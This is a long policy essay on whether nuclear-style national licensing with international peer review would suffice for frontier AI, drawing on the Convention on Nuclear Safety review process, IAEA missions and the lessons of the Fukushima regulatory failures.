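# Whether national licensing with international peer review is enough for frontier AI

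## The question, its terms and a test for whether the model is enough

The question is whether national licensing with international peer review, the arrangement used for nuclear power plants, would be enough for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Under this arrangement, a public authority in the country where a plant stands decides whether a company may build and operate it, sends inspectors, and can order it to shut down. From time to time, experts from other countries examine how well that authority does its job and give advice, which the government may accept or reject.

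Since 2023, public figures have proposed nuclear institutions as models for governing AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) presented two of these proposals together. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes and checks the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, after the agency that regulates American reactors. Guterres's proposal would copy an international organisation, while Altman's would copy a national regulator. Calls for licences and for an international body continued in 2026.

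### Frontier AI and the licence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that people build on them. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary two years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) singles these models out because they could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models.

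A model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. In a training run, a data centre full of specialised chips passes text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers until the model's output improves. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Lawmakers can set a compute threshold in statute, which is the number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Once strangers have copied that file, a regulator cannot recall it the way it can shut down a reactor.

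Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released to the public. A law that takes effect only at release does not cover this use.

A licence is permission that an applicant must get from a public authority before starting an activity, and loses by breaking its conditions. The regulator is the national authority that grants and withdraws licences and inspects their holders. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which covers civil nuclear power plants, requires each member state to prohibit operating a plant without a licence and to provide for suspending, changing or revoking licences. A nuclear licence can cover any stage from the choice of site to the dismantling of the plant. For AI, the likely stages are the start of a training run, internal deployment and public release, and a government would have to choose among them.

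### Safety and safeguards

People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" often treat two separate nuclear regimes as one. Both involve the IAEA, but they have different aims and give outsiders very different powers.

Nuclear safety, meaning the prevention of accidents, is a national matter. Under the preamble to the IAEA's Convention, responsibility for it "rests with the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation". The contracting parties (the states and regional organisations bound by the treaty) report on the safety of their own plants and question one another's reports. Under the IAEA's guidelines for this process, nothing in it should "dilute the national responsibility for nuclear safety". The agency also writes safety standards, which many states adopt, but these do not bind a state in the running of its own plants.

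Peer review here means that experts or officials from other states examine a state's regulation. It results in non-binding advice. One form is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, in which a team organised by the IAEA reviews a regulator at its government's request. Nuclear Engineering International reported on a 12-day mission to South Korea, which has 26 operating reactors. According to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA, "South Korea's Nuclear Safety Level is High"*, the team praised the level of safety and recommended that the law state explicitly who is responsible for safety and that the country consolidate its scattered safety standards.

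Safeguards serve another purpose, to detect nuclear material that a state has diverted to weapons. States without nuclear weapons accept them in agreements under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the IAEA's account of which agreements are in force. The agency's own inspectors examine the material and the sites. In 2024, by the IAEA's count, they carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the 2025 effort used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. This is verification in the full sense, in which outsiders check that a state or developer does what it has declared. It is a much heavier check than a 12-day visit to a regulator's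 offices by invitation.

Confusing nuclear safety with safeguards affects the AI debate. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, describes proposals for a body that would set and monitor safety standards and might also track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil then tests the idea against arms control cases, namely Iran's nuclear programme and the use of chemical weapons by Syria and Russia. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, considers access a key ingredient, meaning that the new agency would know where the biggest data centres are and inspect them. Those are reasonable subjects, but studying them reveals little about whether states can keep one another's safety regulators honest. National licensing with peer review belongs to the safety regime, so safeguards are relevant here only as a contrasting example of more intrusive checking.

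### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

The two camps in this dispute come roughly from different professions. Backovsky and Bryson, writing in 2023 for CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, listed Altman and the AI ethics experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among the supporters of an IAEA-like body. On the other side they listed nuclear experts, who advised against copying nuclear governance closely.

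Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. They fall into four groups: the early history of the technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The work on domestic safety is relatively new and covers aviation, medicines and finance as well as nuclear power. Some authors recommend "affirmative safety", a cornerstone of modern nuclear regulation, under which developers must show that certain risks stay below a level set in advance. Several want a single outside body with a clear mandate and deep technical knowledge to oversee development and testing as well as deployment. Others discuss the reporting of incidents and near misses, or nuclear liability law, which channels the cost of an accident to the plant's operator.

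Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic" that AI safety regulation can build on proven frameworks. The authors expect to adapt those frameworks, because the inner workings of AI models are opaque, technology companies control the models, safety goals may be ambiguous and much of the information is sensitive. But their optimism is about what one state can do with its own developers, not about what happens when a second state regulates badly. The works on international institutions focus mostly on the IAEA, verification and arms control. Peer review of safety regulators falls somewhere between the two groups and barely appears in Hatz's account of the literature.

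The closest thing to a case for it is Cha (2024), *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*. Given AI's rapid advance and worldwide spread, Cha looks to the IAEA's work on nuclear safety for a direction for regulation. Hatz counts Cha among those who see functions worth borrowing from the agency, such as common standards, technical research and cooperation between states. Hatz also cites Cha for two of the differences that limit the borrowing: software is diffuse and changes quickly, so it is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and private industry leads AI, whereas states led early nuclear work. A commentary from RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, similarly argued that a unifying agency could help align diverging American and European rules.

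Afina and Lewis (2023) took the opposite view in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London policy institute Chatham House. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium. These have measurable signatures, inspectors can find tiny traces of them, and a state that cannot get them cannot build the weapon. Afina and Lewis argued that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI, because AI is software with uses everywhere and open-source release makes it difficult or impossible to contain. They also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, but they were writing in June 2023, when models were much weaker.

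Nearly all of this argument is about safeguards. A safety regulator examines a plant whose owner has applied for permission, rather than hunting for traces of hidden plutonium. Afina and Lewis prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged release, audits and risk assessments, which is very close to national licensing. Their international body would resemble the UN's climate panel and supply evidence for governments to deliberate on.

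Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They describe the non-proliferation regime as "an export cartel on nuclear materials" and point out that AI has no input that a cartel could withhold as effectively. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn would also rather copy the Food and Drug Administration or the international body that sets standards for civil aviation. Their main argument doesn't rule out reactor licensing as a model, because reactor licensing never depended on a cartel.

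In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published by the national security outlet War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is steering American policy off course. One of her examples is a 2024 report to Congress that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. She does find the comparison useful on one point, which is that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. That worry, if anything, favours licensing, since a licence takes the decision out of one person's hands. But Gibbons also observes that the harm from AI occurs when people with malicious aims use a model that is already in circulation. This objection does apply to the safety model, because a reactor accident begins inside a plant that the regulator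 can inspect, while much of the harm from AI would begin with users unknown to the regulator.

Some objections no longer apply when the subject is safety: that AI has no counterpart to plutonium's signature, that it has no cartel, and that weapons inspectors have had trouble with enforcement. The remaining objections are harder to answer. People can copy model weights, the technology may change faster than institutions respond, and governments disagree about how large the risk is. In the October 2026 podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks, and should come first. They may well be right about the order, but that doesn't settle whether domestic governance with outside advice would be enough.

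### Four conditions

For national licensing with peer review to be enough, four things have to be true.

1. Coverage: every state where developers build frontier AI licenses it.
2. Strictness: the conditions of those licences reflect the harm that a model could do worldwide, and not only the harm within the licensing state.
3. Detection: outside review notices when a regulator is failing.
4. Correction: someone puts the failure right before it leads to serious harm.

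None of them can replace another. If nine states license frontier AI and a tenth does not, a developer in the tenth can train a dangerous model, and its weights or effects can cross any border. If all ten issue licences but each counts only its own citizens' losses, the licence conditions will be too weak wherever most of the victims would live abroad. Good rules do not help if the regulator lacks staff or defers to the company it oversees, and nobody outside finds out. Finding out is not enough either, because peer reviewers can only advise.

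The effects of the last two conditions multiply. Suppose that reviewers notice a share *d* of failing regulators and that governments fix a share *c* of those in time. If all the failures are equally dangerous, review removes *d* × *c* of the danger they create. To use invented figures, if *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, review removes 9 per cent of the danger and leaves 91 per cent. Perfect detection would remove only one more percentage point, so the effort should go into correction. The calculation also omits regulators that faithfully enforce weak conditions. Such a regulator is not failing by its own standard, and reviewers will pass it unless they bring a stricter one.

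"Enough" means an acceptable risk, since no licensing system eliminates risk and the nuclear one does not try to. Three rules in the IAEA's Convention leave room for states to consider cost. States must make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to their older plants. They should plan to close any plant that cannot reach the required level of safety, but may consider energy needs and economic impact when setting the date. They must also keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", within national limits.

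Governments have not agreed on a risk threshold for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a risk threshold as a measure of how much risk a society is willing to bear, and traces the accepted thresholds back to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. According to the paper, AI companies and safety organisations have set their own tolerances instead, skewed by talk of an arms race and by speculative existential risks. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, look to nuclear energy and aviation for help in setting thresholds for AI.

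However, a nuclear figure for acceptable risk would need adjusting for frontier AI, because the same yearly chance of an accident is harder to accept when a single failure could hurt people in every country than when most of the damage stays in one region. Two governments could agree on all the evidence about the four conditions and still disagree on whether the arrangement is enough, because one will tolerate more risk than the other. An adviser can narrow that disagreement by asking the government, before the assessment starts, what level of risk it would accept and on whose behalf.

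## How nuclear licensing and peer review work, step by step

### One reactor from site to closure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, licensed the Vogtle 3 power reactor in Waynesboro, Georgia, in February 2012, and the reactor entered commercial operation in July 2023. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, Vogtle 3 and its twin, Vogtle 4, were the first new nuclear units built in the United States in more than three decades. Details differ between countries, but the stages come in much the same order everywhere, and at most stages the company has to prove something before it may continue.

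According to the IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, a licence generally covers one stage of a plant's life. A stage may also contain hold points, where the company must wait until the regulator lets it continue, according to a draft revision of the same guide. Under American law, a company can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or it can apply for a combined licence that covers both, as Southern Nuclear did at Vogtle.

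The applicant must first identify the most severe earthquakes, floods and other natural events that could hit the site. The design must withstand them with a margin, because historical records are short and inexact. The applicant must also consider accidents at nearby factories, military bases and transport routes. NRC rules favour thinly populated areas, but a remote site cannot make up for a reactor that would otherwise be too dangerous. The applicant also needs emergency plans to evacuate people within 10 miles of the plant and protect those within 50.

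The applicant must show that the design has "defence in depth", meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure releases radioactive material. Applicants for new American plants must also carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is to damage the reactor core, and show that the main barriers would hold if a large airliner hit the plant. A manufacturer can have a design reviewed in this way before anyone has chosen a site. NuScale, an American company, applied in 2016 for approval of a small reactor. The NRC approved the design in August 2020 and certified it in January 2023.

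During construction, the regulator checks whether the company is building the plant as approved. A combined licence comes with a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion for passing. Southern Nuclear notified the NRC on 29 July 2022 that it had completed the whole list for Vogtle 3. The company could not load fuel until the NRC had found that the plant met every criterion.

This hold point matters most because a finished reactor without fuel cannot have a reactor accident, so the regulator can compare the plant with the approved design while a mistake is still harmless. A training run has no equally clear dividing point. A regulator could order a pause partway through, but the weights would already contain whatever the model had learned.

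Once the plant is running, the operator has to keep it within limits derived from the safety analysis and report significant incidents, and the regulator has to check that it does. The NRC combines daily oversight with scheduled, targeted and special inspections. Because inspectors cannot look at everything, one of the scheduled inspections examines whether the company finds and fixes its own problems.

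An operator has to make its case again before changing the plant in a way that affects safety. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026), in which other states assessed the Swedish system, says that the Forsmark 1 reactor received permission in 2023 for trial operation at a higher power level. The regulator can also demand changes the operator did not request. In 2019, eight years after the Fukushima accident, the NRC issued a rule requiring American operators to prepare for external events more severe than their plants' designers had assumed.

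Many countries require a periodic safety review, a comprehensive re-examination of the plant, because small changes accumulate, equipment ages and knowledge improves. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* gives a typical interval of ten years and treats the review as an addition to routine inspection. Swedish operators use an extended version to prove that an ageing reactor can run safely until the next review. In the United States, operators face a comparable test when they apply to renew a licence, and the NRC has established a basis for renewals that allow a plant to operate for up to 80 years.

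A regulator that is not satisfied can suspend, modify or revoke the licence. Supervision continues after the plant closes. Under the Convention, a power plant remains a nuclear installation until the operator has permanently removed all the fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a dismantling programme. Lithuania has now passed that point. VATESI, the country's regulator, reported in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that its delegation had for the first time represented a state with no operating nuclear installations.

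### What states promise one another

The IAEA's Convention turns most of these national steps into duties that states owe one another. Article 7 requires each contracting party to set national safety requirements, license its nuclear plants and have them inspected. Article 8 requires the regulator to have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The state must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, since officials whose job is to get reactors built have a reason to overlook defects. The article does not specify how independent of each other the two organisations must be, so a government could claim to comply while the same minister appoints the heads of both.

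Article 9 places the prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder, so a company cannot excuse an accident by saying that an inspector had approved the plant.

Article 14 calls for safety assessments before construction, before commissioning and throughout operation. Under Article 17, a state must evaluate how a proposed plant would affect people and the environment. It must also consult other parties in the vicinity that an accident is likely to affect and, on request, give them enough information to make their own assessment. These neighbours cannot veto the plant. "In the vicinity" is a workable category for radioactive fallout but has no obvious equivalent for software. Article 18 requires several layers of protection and technology proven by experience, testing or analysis. Under Article 19, initial permission to operate depends on a safety analysis and a commissioning programme,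 and states must share important operating experience with one another.

Almost none of these articles contains a number. The preamble commits the parties to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards, so two regulators can both comply even if one is much stricter than the other. In 2015 the parties considered amending Article 18 but instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which, as the NRC notes, creates no new requirements.

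The preamble also describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention". The treaty does not provide for international inspectors or penalties for states that break their promises. If parties disagree about its meaning, Article 29 requires them to consult one another at a meeting. A party can leave on a year's notice. The incentive is supposed to come from the states' shared interest in avoiding accidents and from the discomfort of defending a poor record in front of other regulators. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Washington, 1997) argued that collegial review of this kind could be effective when accompanied by peer pressure and public scrutiny.

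Washington's history of the subject suggests that the lack of inspections was deliberate. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would have controlled every phase of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1960 the IAEA adopted rules under which it could send safety inspectors to certain facilities, by agreement with the states concerned, but it never carried out an uninvited safety inspection. When it revised the rules in 1976, it replaced "inspections" with "safety missions". The new rules still allowed the agency to start a mission on its own initiative, but by 1997 it had never done so. Adding an inspection clause to an AI treaty may therefore not strengthen it, because the power could go unused in the same way.

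### The tenth review cycle

Articles 5 and 20 contain the Convention's main working duty. Each party must write a report on how it meets its obligations, and the parties must meet at least every three years to review the reports. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) set the time limits, and the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) gives the dates for the tenth and latest cycle.

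| Step | Time before the meeting | Tenth cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Parties form groups and elect officers | About 19 months | 5 September 2024 |
| Deadline for national reports | 7.5 months | 1 September 2025 |
| Deadline for written questions | 4 months | 15 December 2025 |
| Deadline for written answers | 1 month | 16 March 2026 |
| Review meeting in Vienna | | 13–24 April 2026 |

The next meeting will run from 9 to 20 April 2029.

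Nearly a hundred delegations cannot study every report closely, so the parties divide into country groups. There were seven in 2026. The IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), the Chinese edition of the current guidelines, sets out how the groups are formed. The secretariat sorts the parties into four categories, from those with large nuclear programmes to those with no plants and no plans for any, and draws lots within each category. If three of the seven parties with the most reactors land in one group, the secretariat repeats the draw. Each group therefore mixes large nuclear states with small ones and with states that have no reactors. Any party may send written questions to any other, in its own group or not, through a restricted database.

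The Convention had 98 contracting parties in April 2026: 97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Thirty-seven of them had nuclear power plants, including plants under construction or permanently shut down. Iran has a power reactor at Bushehr but is not a party, and the Convention provides no way to compel it to join.

Eighty-seven parties attended, but eight of them gave no presentation. Thirteen submitted no national report, and another 11, including China, submitted theirs late. Thirty-three asked no written questions. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's own summary, a relatively high number of parties met their review obligations only in part, which makes the process less effective. The presidents of earlier meetings had noted a similar problem.

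These figures are less serious than they look. None of the parties that stayed away or failed to report operates a nuclear power plant, so no reactor missed review because of their absence. It is a little more troubling that 33 parties asked no questions, because they include Mexico, which operates a plant and presumably has a regulator able to ask good ones.

The parties that took part submitted 5,481 written questions, an average of about 84 for each party that asked any. They received 5,246 answers on time and 156 late, and 79 questions went unanswered. Only Bangladesh, Lebanon and Tunisia failed to respond to their questions. Bangladesh's failure matters most because it is building its first nuclear plant.

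The country groups met in Vienna on five days. Each delegation, normally led by the national regulator, presents its report and answers questions, and the group discusses it. A rapporteur, who must come from a country outside the group, drafts a country review report beforehand, and the group then revises and adopts it. Its findings can include "challenges", which are difficult issues or weaknesses that the state needs to remedy, and "suggestions", which are areas for improvement. In 2026 the groups recorded 221 critical findings (164 challenges and 57 suggestions) and 229 favourable ones (207 "areas of good performance" and 22 "good practices").

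The rules weaken the pressure reviewers can apply. A group adopts its findings by consensus, and the state under review is a member, so it can refuse to agree to criticism it dislikes. The debates are confidential under Article 27, and country review reports go into the restricted database. The secretariat publishes each national report within 90 days of the meeting unless the state that wrote it objects. Only 12 parties had put theirs on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting.

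Under the guidelines, the public summary does not name a state when it raises a safety concern. The 2026 summary names every party that stayed away or whose national report was late or missing, but it attributes the meeting's most serious problem only to "one Contracting Party" that had lost control of an installation because of armed conflict. It identifies the installation, the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, only by its initials in a footnote. Governments could be blunter in their own statements. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed Russia's invasion and its presence at the plant for preventing the Ukrainian authorities from exercising effective regulatory control.

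These rules allow very little public scrutiny, which Washington's argument for peer review relied on as well as peer pressure. Still, regulators may admit more to colleagues in private than they would in public, and the summary does describe the discussions as lively and frank.

The parties also noted that methods and outcomes differed between groups, even though the groups had checklists to help them award "good practices" and "areas of good performance" more consistently. A count of findings is therefore a poor way to compare regulators.

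### What the reviewers told Sweden

Sweden's regulator published its country review report, although the pages are marked "Restricted", so readers can see what a well-run national system gains from the process. Sweden has six reactors in operation and has shut down seven. Its government wants new nuclear capacity equal to two large reactors by 2035 and ten by 2045. Sweden belonged to a group of 14 parties that included Russia, Hungary and the Netherlands, which have nuclear plants, and states such as Austria and Singapore, which generate no nuclear power. Two of the 14, Bahrain and Bolivia, did not come to Vienna.

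Sweden asked other parties 99 questions and delivered 127 answers on time. The group first went back to the two challenges from the previous meeting, one of which was to build up expertise in the regulator and the industry before new construction began. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority had grown from 315 employees at the end of 2023 to 394 at the end of 2025, and the group closed the regulator's part of that challenge. Outside review probably helped, but the Swedish government also had its own reasons to hire nuclear inspectors, since it plans to build ten reactors.

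The group then set two new challenges. The regulator has to divide its staff between licensing new plants and supervising the old ones, without knowing how many applications will arrive or when. The government still has to adopt a national strategy for nuclear expertise. IRRS missions had already made recommendations on competence for safety in 2012 and 2022. The regulator sent the government a proposal for a strategy in 2022, and the government presented a broader strategy for education and research in science and technology in February 2025. In April 2026, 14 years after the first recommendation, the reviewers still considered the national strategy unfinished. Sweden is rich and cooperative, and it disputes none of this. The regulator could do its own part with more money, but the rest needed a government decision, which the reviewers could not speed up.

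The findings for the United States at the previous meeting, in 2023, were similar. The NRC lists six challenges, including preparing to license new reactor types and improving the programme for overseeing existing plants. The group also asked the United States to settle the scope and timing of a future IRRS mission. Neither country's list contains a finding that a particular plant is unsafe or that the regulator has deferred to a company. One reason may be that both regulators are sound. Another is that the reviewers work from a report the state wrote about itself and make no site visits.

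### An IRRS mission in order

Reviewers on an Integrated Regulatory Review Service mission get a closer view because they visit the country. The IAEA's *IRRS home* describes the procedure.

A peer review mission begins with a formal request from the government, usually two to three years before the visit. The IAEA can recommend that a state consider a mission and send a draft proposal, but it cannot come uninvited. A government can, however, commit in advance to inviting reviews. Maltese law requires the national radiation board to assess the country's framework at least once every ten years and invite an international peer review of it.

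The host and the IAEA then agree on the scope. A full mission covers ten modules, including the government's responsibilities, licensing, inspection, enforcement and emergency planning. The host can ask to leave out particular agencies or facilities, but it should give reasons, and the mission then counts as limited in scope.

The regulator then assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. Officials answer sets of questions derived from the IAEA's safety standards and attach documents as evidence. They compare their answers with the standards and draw up a plan to fix the gaps. This stage may provide much of a mission's value, because the regulator has to look systematically for its own weaknesses. But a regulator that does not want to find them can do this badly, and the visitors will start from what it has written. The team leader and the host settle the terms of reference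 six to nine months before the visit. The host sends its self-assessment and supporting documents two months before the visit.

The team typically has 12 to 21 members, a mix of IAEA staff and experienced regulators from other countries. The IAEA selects them in consultation with the host to avoid conflicts of interest. A senior regulator leads the team. Scott Morris of the NRC led a mission to Spain, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework*, and Mark Foy, formerly Britain's chief nuclear inspector, led one to China. Britain and the United States could send such people because they had run their own nuclear regulators for decades.

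The visit lasts 9 to 15 days. The team reads documents, interviews officials and watches the regulator's staff at work. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA assesses Korea's nuclear safety regulations* reports that in South Korea the team also interviewed people from the company that runs the nuclear plants and observed national inspections at one plant in operation and another under construction. Watching an inspection is better than only reading a report about it, because the team may see the inspector miss something. But the inspector knows the team is watching, and the team has time to examine only a sample of the national system.

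Before leaving, the team gives the host a draft report to check for factual errors. The report makes recommendations on matters directly relevant to safety under the IAEA's formal requirements, and suggestions for improvements that those requirements do not strictly demand. The final report should follow within two months of the host's comments, usually with the same findings. The IAEA encourages the host to publish it, but the host decides whether to do so.

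Two to four years later, a follow-up mission, which the host must also request, can check what the government has done about the findings. Sweden received a full mission in November 2022 and has asked for its follow-up in spring 2027, slightly later than the IAEA suggests. On the recommended timetable, four to seven years pass between the first request and the follow-up. A frontier model that a regulator was working on at the time of the request would be obsolete long before anyone checked whether the regulator had improved.

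The IAEA carried out 149 missions from 2006 to 2024, about eight a year. The gaps between visits to the same country can be long. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* reports that China had 32 operating reactors during its 2016 mission. It had 59 when the next team arrived.

### Reviews of individual plants

The IAEA also reviews individual plants, and people easily mistake these missions for reviews of the regulator. The best known, by its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), examine how an operator runs its plant, while IRRS missions examine the authority responsible for supervising the operator. Washington describes the OSART method as on-site technical review by people who operate nuclear plants themselves, whereas the Convention's procedure monitors whether states comply with a treaty. OSART and IRRS teams both come by invitation and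 can only advise.

Plant reviews tend to produce concrete findings. In October 2024 a specialised IAEA team examined preparations for long-term operation at the Oskarshamn 3 reactor in Sweden. It identified nine good performances and 12 areas for further improvement, compared with the two challenges and one suggestion that Sweden received as a country in 2026. The industry also reviews its own plants through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025) lists, as one aim of the reviews before start-up, giving the operator's chief executive an independent picture of whether the plant is ready.

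A state could host every kind of plant review and still have a weak regulator, because a good operator can run a safe plant under poor supervision. A team that finds the regulator's rules and staff in order may also miss an unsafe plant, because it does not examine every reactor in the country. A government that wanted both kinds of review for frontier AI would need one group of outsiders with access to the developer's models and staff, and another with access to the regulator's files.

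## What nuclear peer review found, missed and failed to change

Japan is the clearest test of nuclear peer review. A team organised by the IAEA reviewed the country's regulator in June 2007, and less than four years later three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant the regulator supervised. Inquiries and later IAEA teams examined the same issues, so readers can compare what the 2007 reviewers noticed with what turned out to matter.

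### Six days in Tokyo

The IRRS mission lasted from 25 to 30 June 2007. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), André-Claude Lacoste, president of the French regulator, led ten experts from nine countries, with support from the agency's staff. Japan set the scope, which included power plants and how the regulator informed the public but left out radiation protection. The team read the regulator's self-assessment, interviewed officials, watched an inspection and visited the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. On 16 July, an earthquake stronger than its designers had allowed for struck the plant. Nobody had asked the team to recalculate the hazards at any site, because an IRRS mission examines how the regulator works.

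Two public bodies shared responsibility for reactor safety. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) licensed and inspected plants, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy. The Nuclear Safety Commission, attached to the Cabinet Office, double-checked NISA's licensing reviews and wrote guides that NISA applied. The team recommended clarifying the two bodies' roles, especially in writing safety guides.

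The team also called the legal framework comprehensive, listed more than a dozen good practices and commended Japan for revising its laws after incidents. It was generous about NISA's independence, judging the agency "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency and suggesting only that legislation could reflect this more clearly in future. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety before promotion if the two conflicted. But it is hard to tell from such a law what officials do when a power company objects to an expensive order.

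The team was more critical of inspections. Japanese law fixed their type and frequency, so NISA could not easily change them. Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but they could interview staff and demand documents only during set periods. Outside those periods they sometimes relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that inspectors have the authority to inspect at any time.

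The team also noticed that Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than those a plant's designers had planned for. The authorities considered such rules unnecessary because they believed preventive measures already made the plants safe enough. Companies prepared for severe accidents voluntarily, at NISA's strong request. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to the problem. A suggestion was the weaker of the team's two kinds of advice, and NISA could follow this one for years without issuing any rules.

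The team listed five high priorities. They included clarifying the roles of the two bodies, but not inspectors' access, severe accidents or NISA's legal independence. Another priority was for NISA to foster frank relations with industry based on mutual respect, because the team had the impression that NISA tended to overrule operators rather than listen to them.

### What mattered at Fukushima

In its 2010 report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Japan said it "has ensured implementation" of the treaty. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs 2015), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes this claim and concludes that Japan was probably falling short at the time, particularly on regulatory independence and plant siting. The other parties could question the report, but the treaty gave them no way to make Japan comply.

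On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power supply. About 44 minutes later a tsunami reached the plant and rose to a height of 14 to 15 metres, above the main ground level of 10 metres. The water disabled most of the emergency power and the pumps that carried heat to the sea.

The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), reassessed the tsunami hazard in 2002. Its estimate almost doubled to 5.7 metres, above the level of some pumps needed for cooling, so TEPCO raised the pump motors. It did this work voluntarily, outside the licence, and an IAEA mission found in 2011 that NISA had never reviewed the new estimate or the changes to the plant. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission issued new guidance on earthquakes and tsunamis, but it contained no concrete criteria or method for reassessing tsunami hazards. NISA asked every operator to recheck its plants against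 the guidance, and TEPCO had no results by the time of the accident. In 2007 Japanese officials presented new guides for seismic design to the IRRS team as an example of their progress in using risk information, and the team was satisfied with the general policy.

The same 2011 mission noted that the IRRS team had raised the unclear division of roles and NISA's independence four years earlier. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident concluded that the advice on severe accidents "did not stimulate further efforts in this area". The IAEA also found that the lack of binding requirements had contributed to TEPCO's poor preparation. The company's accident plans assumed that workers would have working instruments and would soon restore power, and it had not trained its staff for a long blackout.

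The Japanese parliament's independent commission went further. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reported that the commission's ten members held 900 hours of hearings and found that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control. According to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*, the commission concluded that long-standing collusion had created the conditions for an accident that could and should have been avoided.

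The IRRS team had worried that NISA was too high-handed with operators, whereas the commission concluded that it was too submissive. Both may be partly right, since a regulator can be domineering over paperwork and still give way on costly upgrades. Even so, a team of senior regulators spent six days with NISA and concluded that it was effectively independent. They noticed several weaknesses that later mattered, but missed NISA's submissiveness to operators, which helps to explain why nobody had fixed them.

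### The missions of 2016, 2020 and 2026

In September 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority. This resolved the confusion of roles that the IRRS team had asked Japan to fix five years earlier. In 2013 the new authority introduced binding rules on severe accidents and stricter rules on tsunamis.

A much larger IRRS team, with 19 experts from 17 countries, arrived in January 2016. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) praises the new authority's independence and transparency, and how quickly it had put the lessons of the accident into law. But the team noted that the approach to inspection was essentially the same as nine years earlier. Some inspections could begin only after the operator had applied for them. If an inspector noticed something wrong on a daily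 visit, senior officials had to approve a proper inspection before anyone could order a correction. In one control room, the reviewers watched inspectors tick off indicators on a checklist while ignoring many alarms and what the operators were doing.

This time Japan acted on the advice. Parliament amended the law in 2017, and a new inspection system took effect in April 2020. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020) dates the follow-up visit to 14 to 21 January 2020. The team found significant progress, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that Japan had carried out many of the 2016 recommendations, including one to allow unannounced inspections at any time. The first team had asked for free access almost 13 years earlier.

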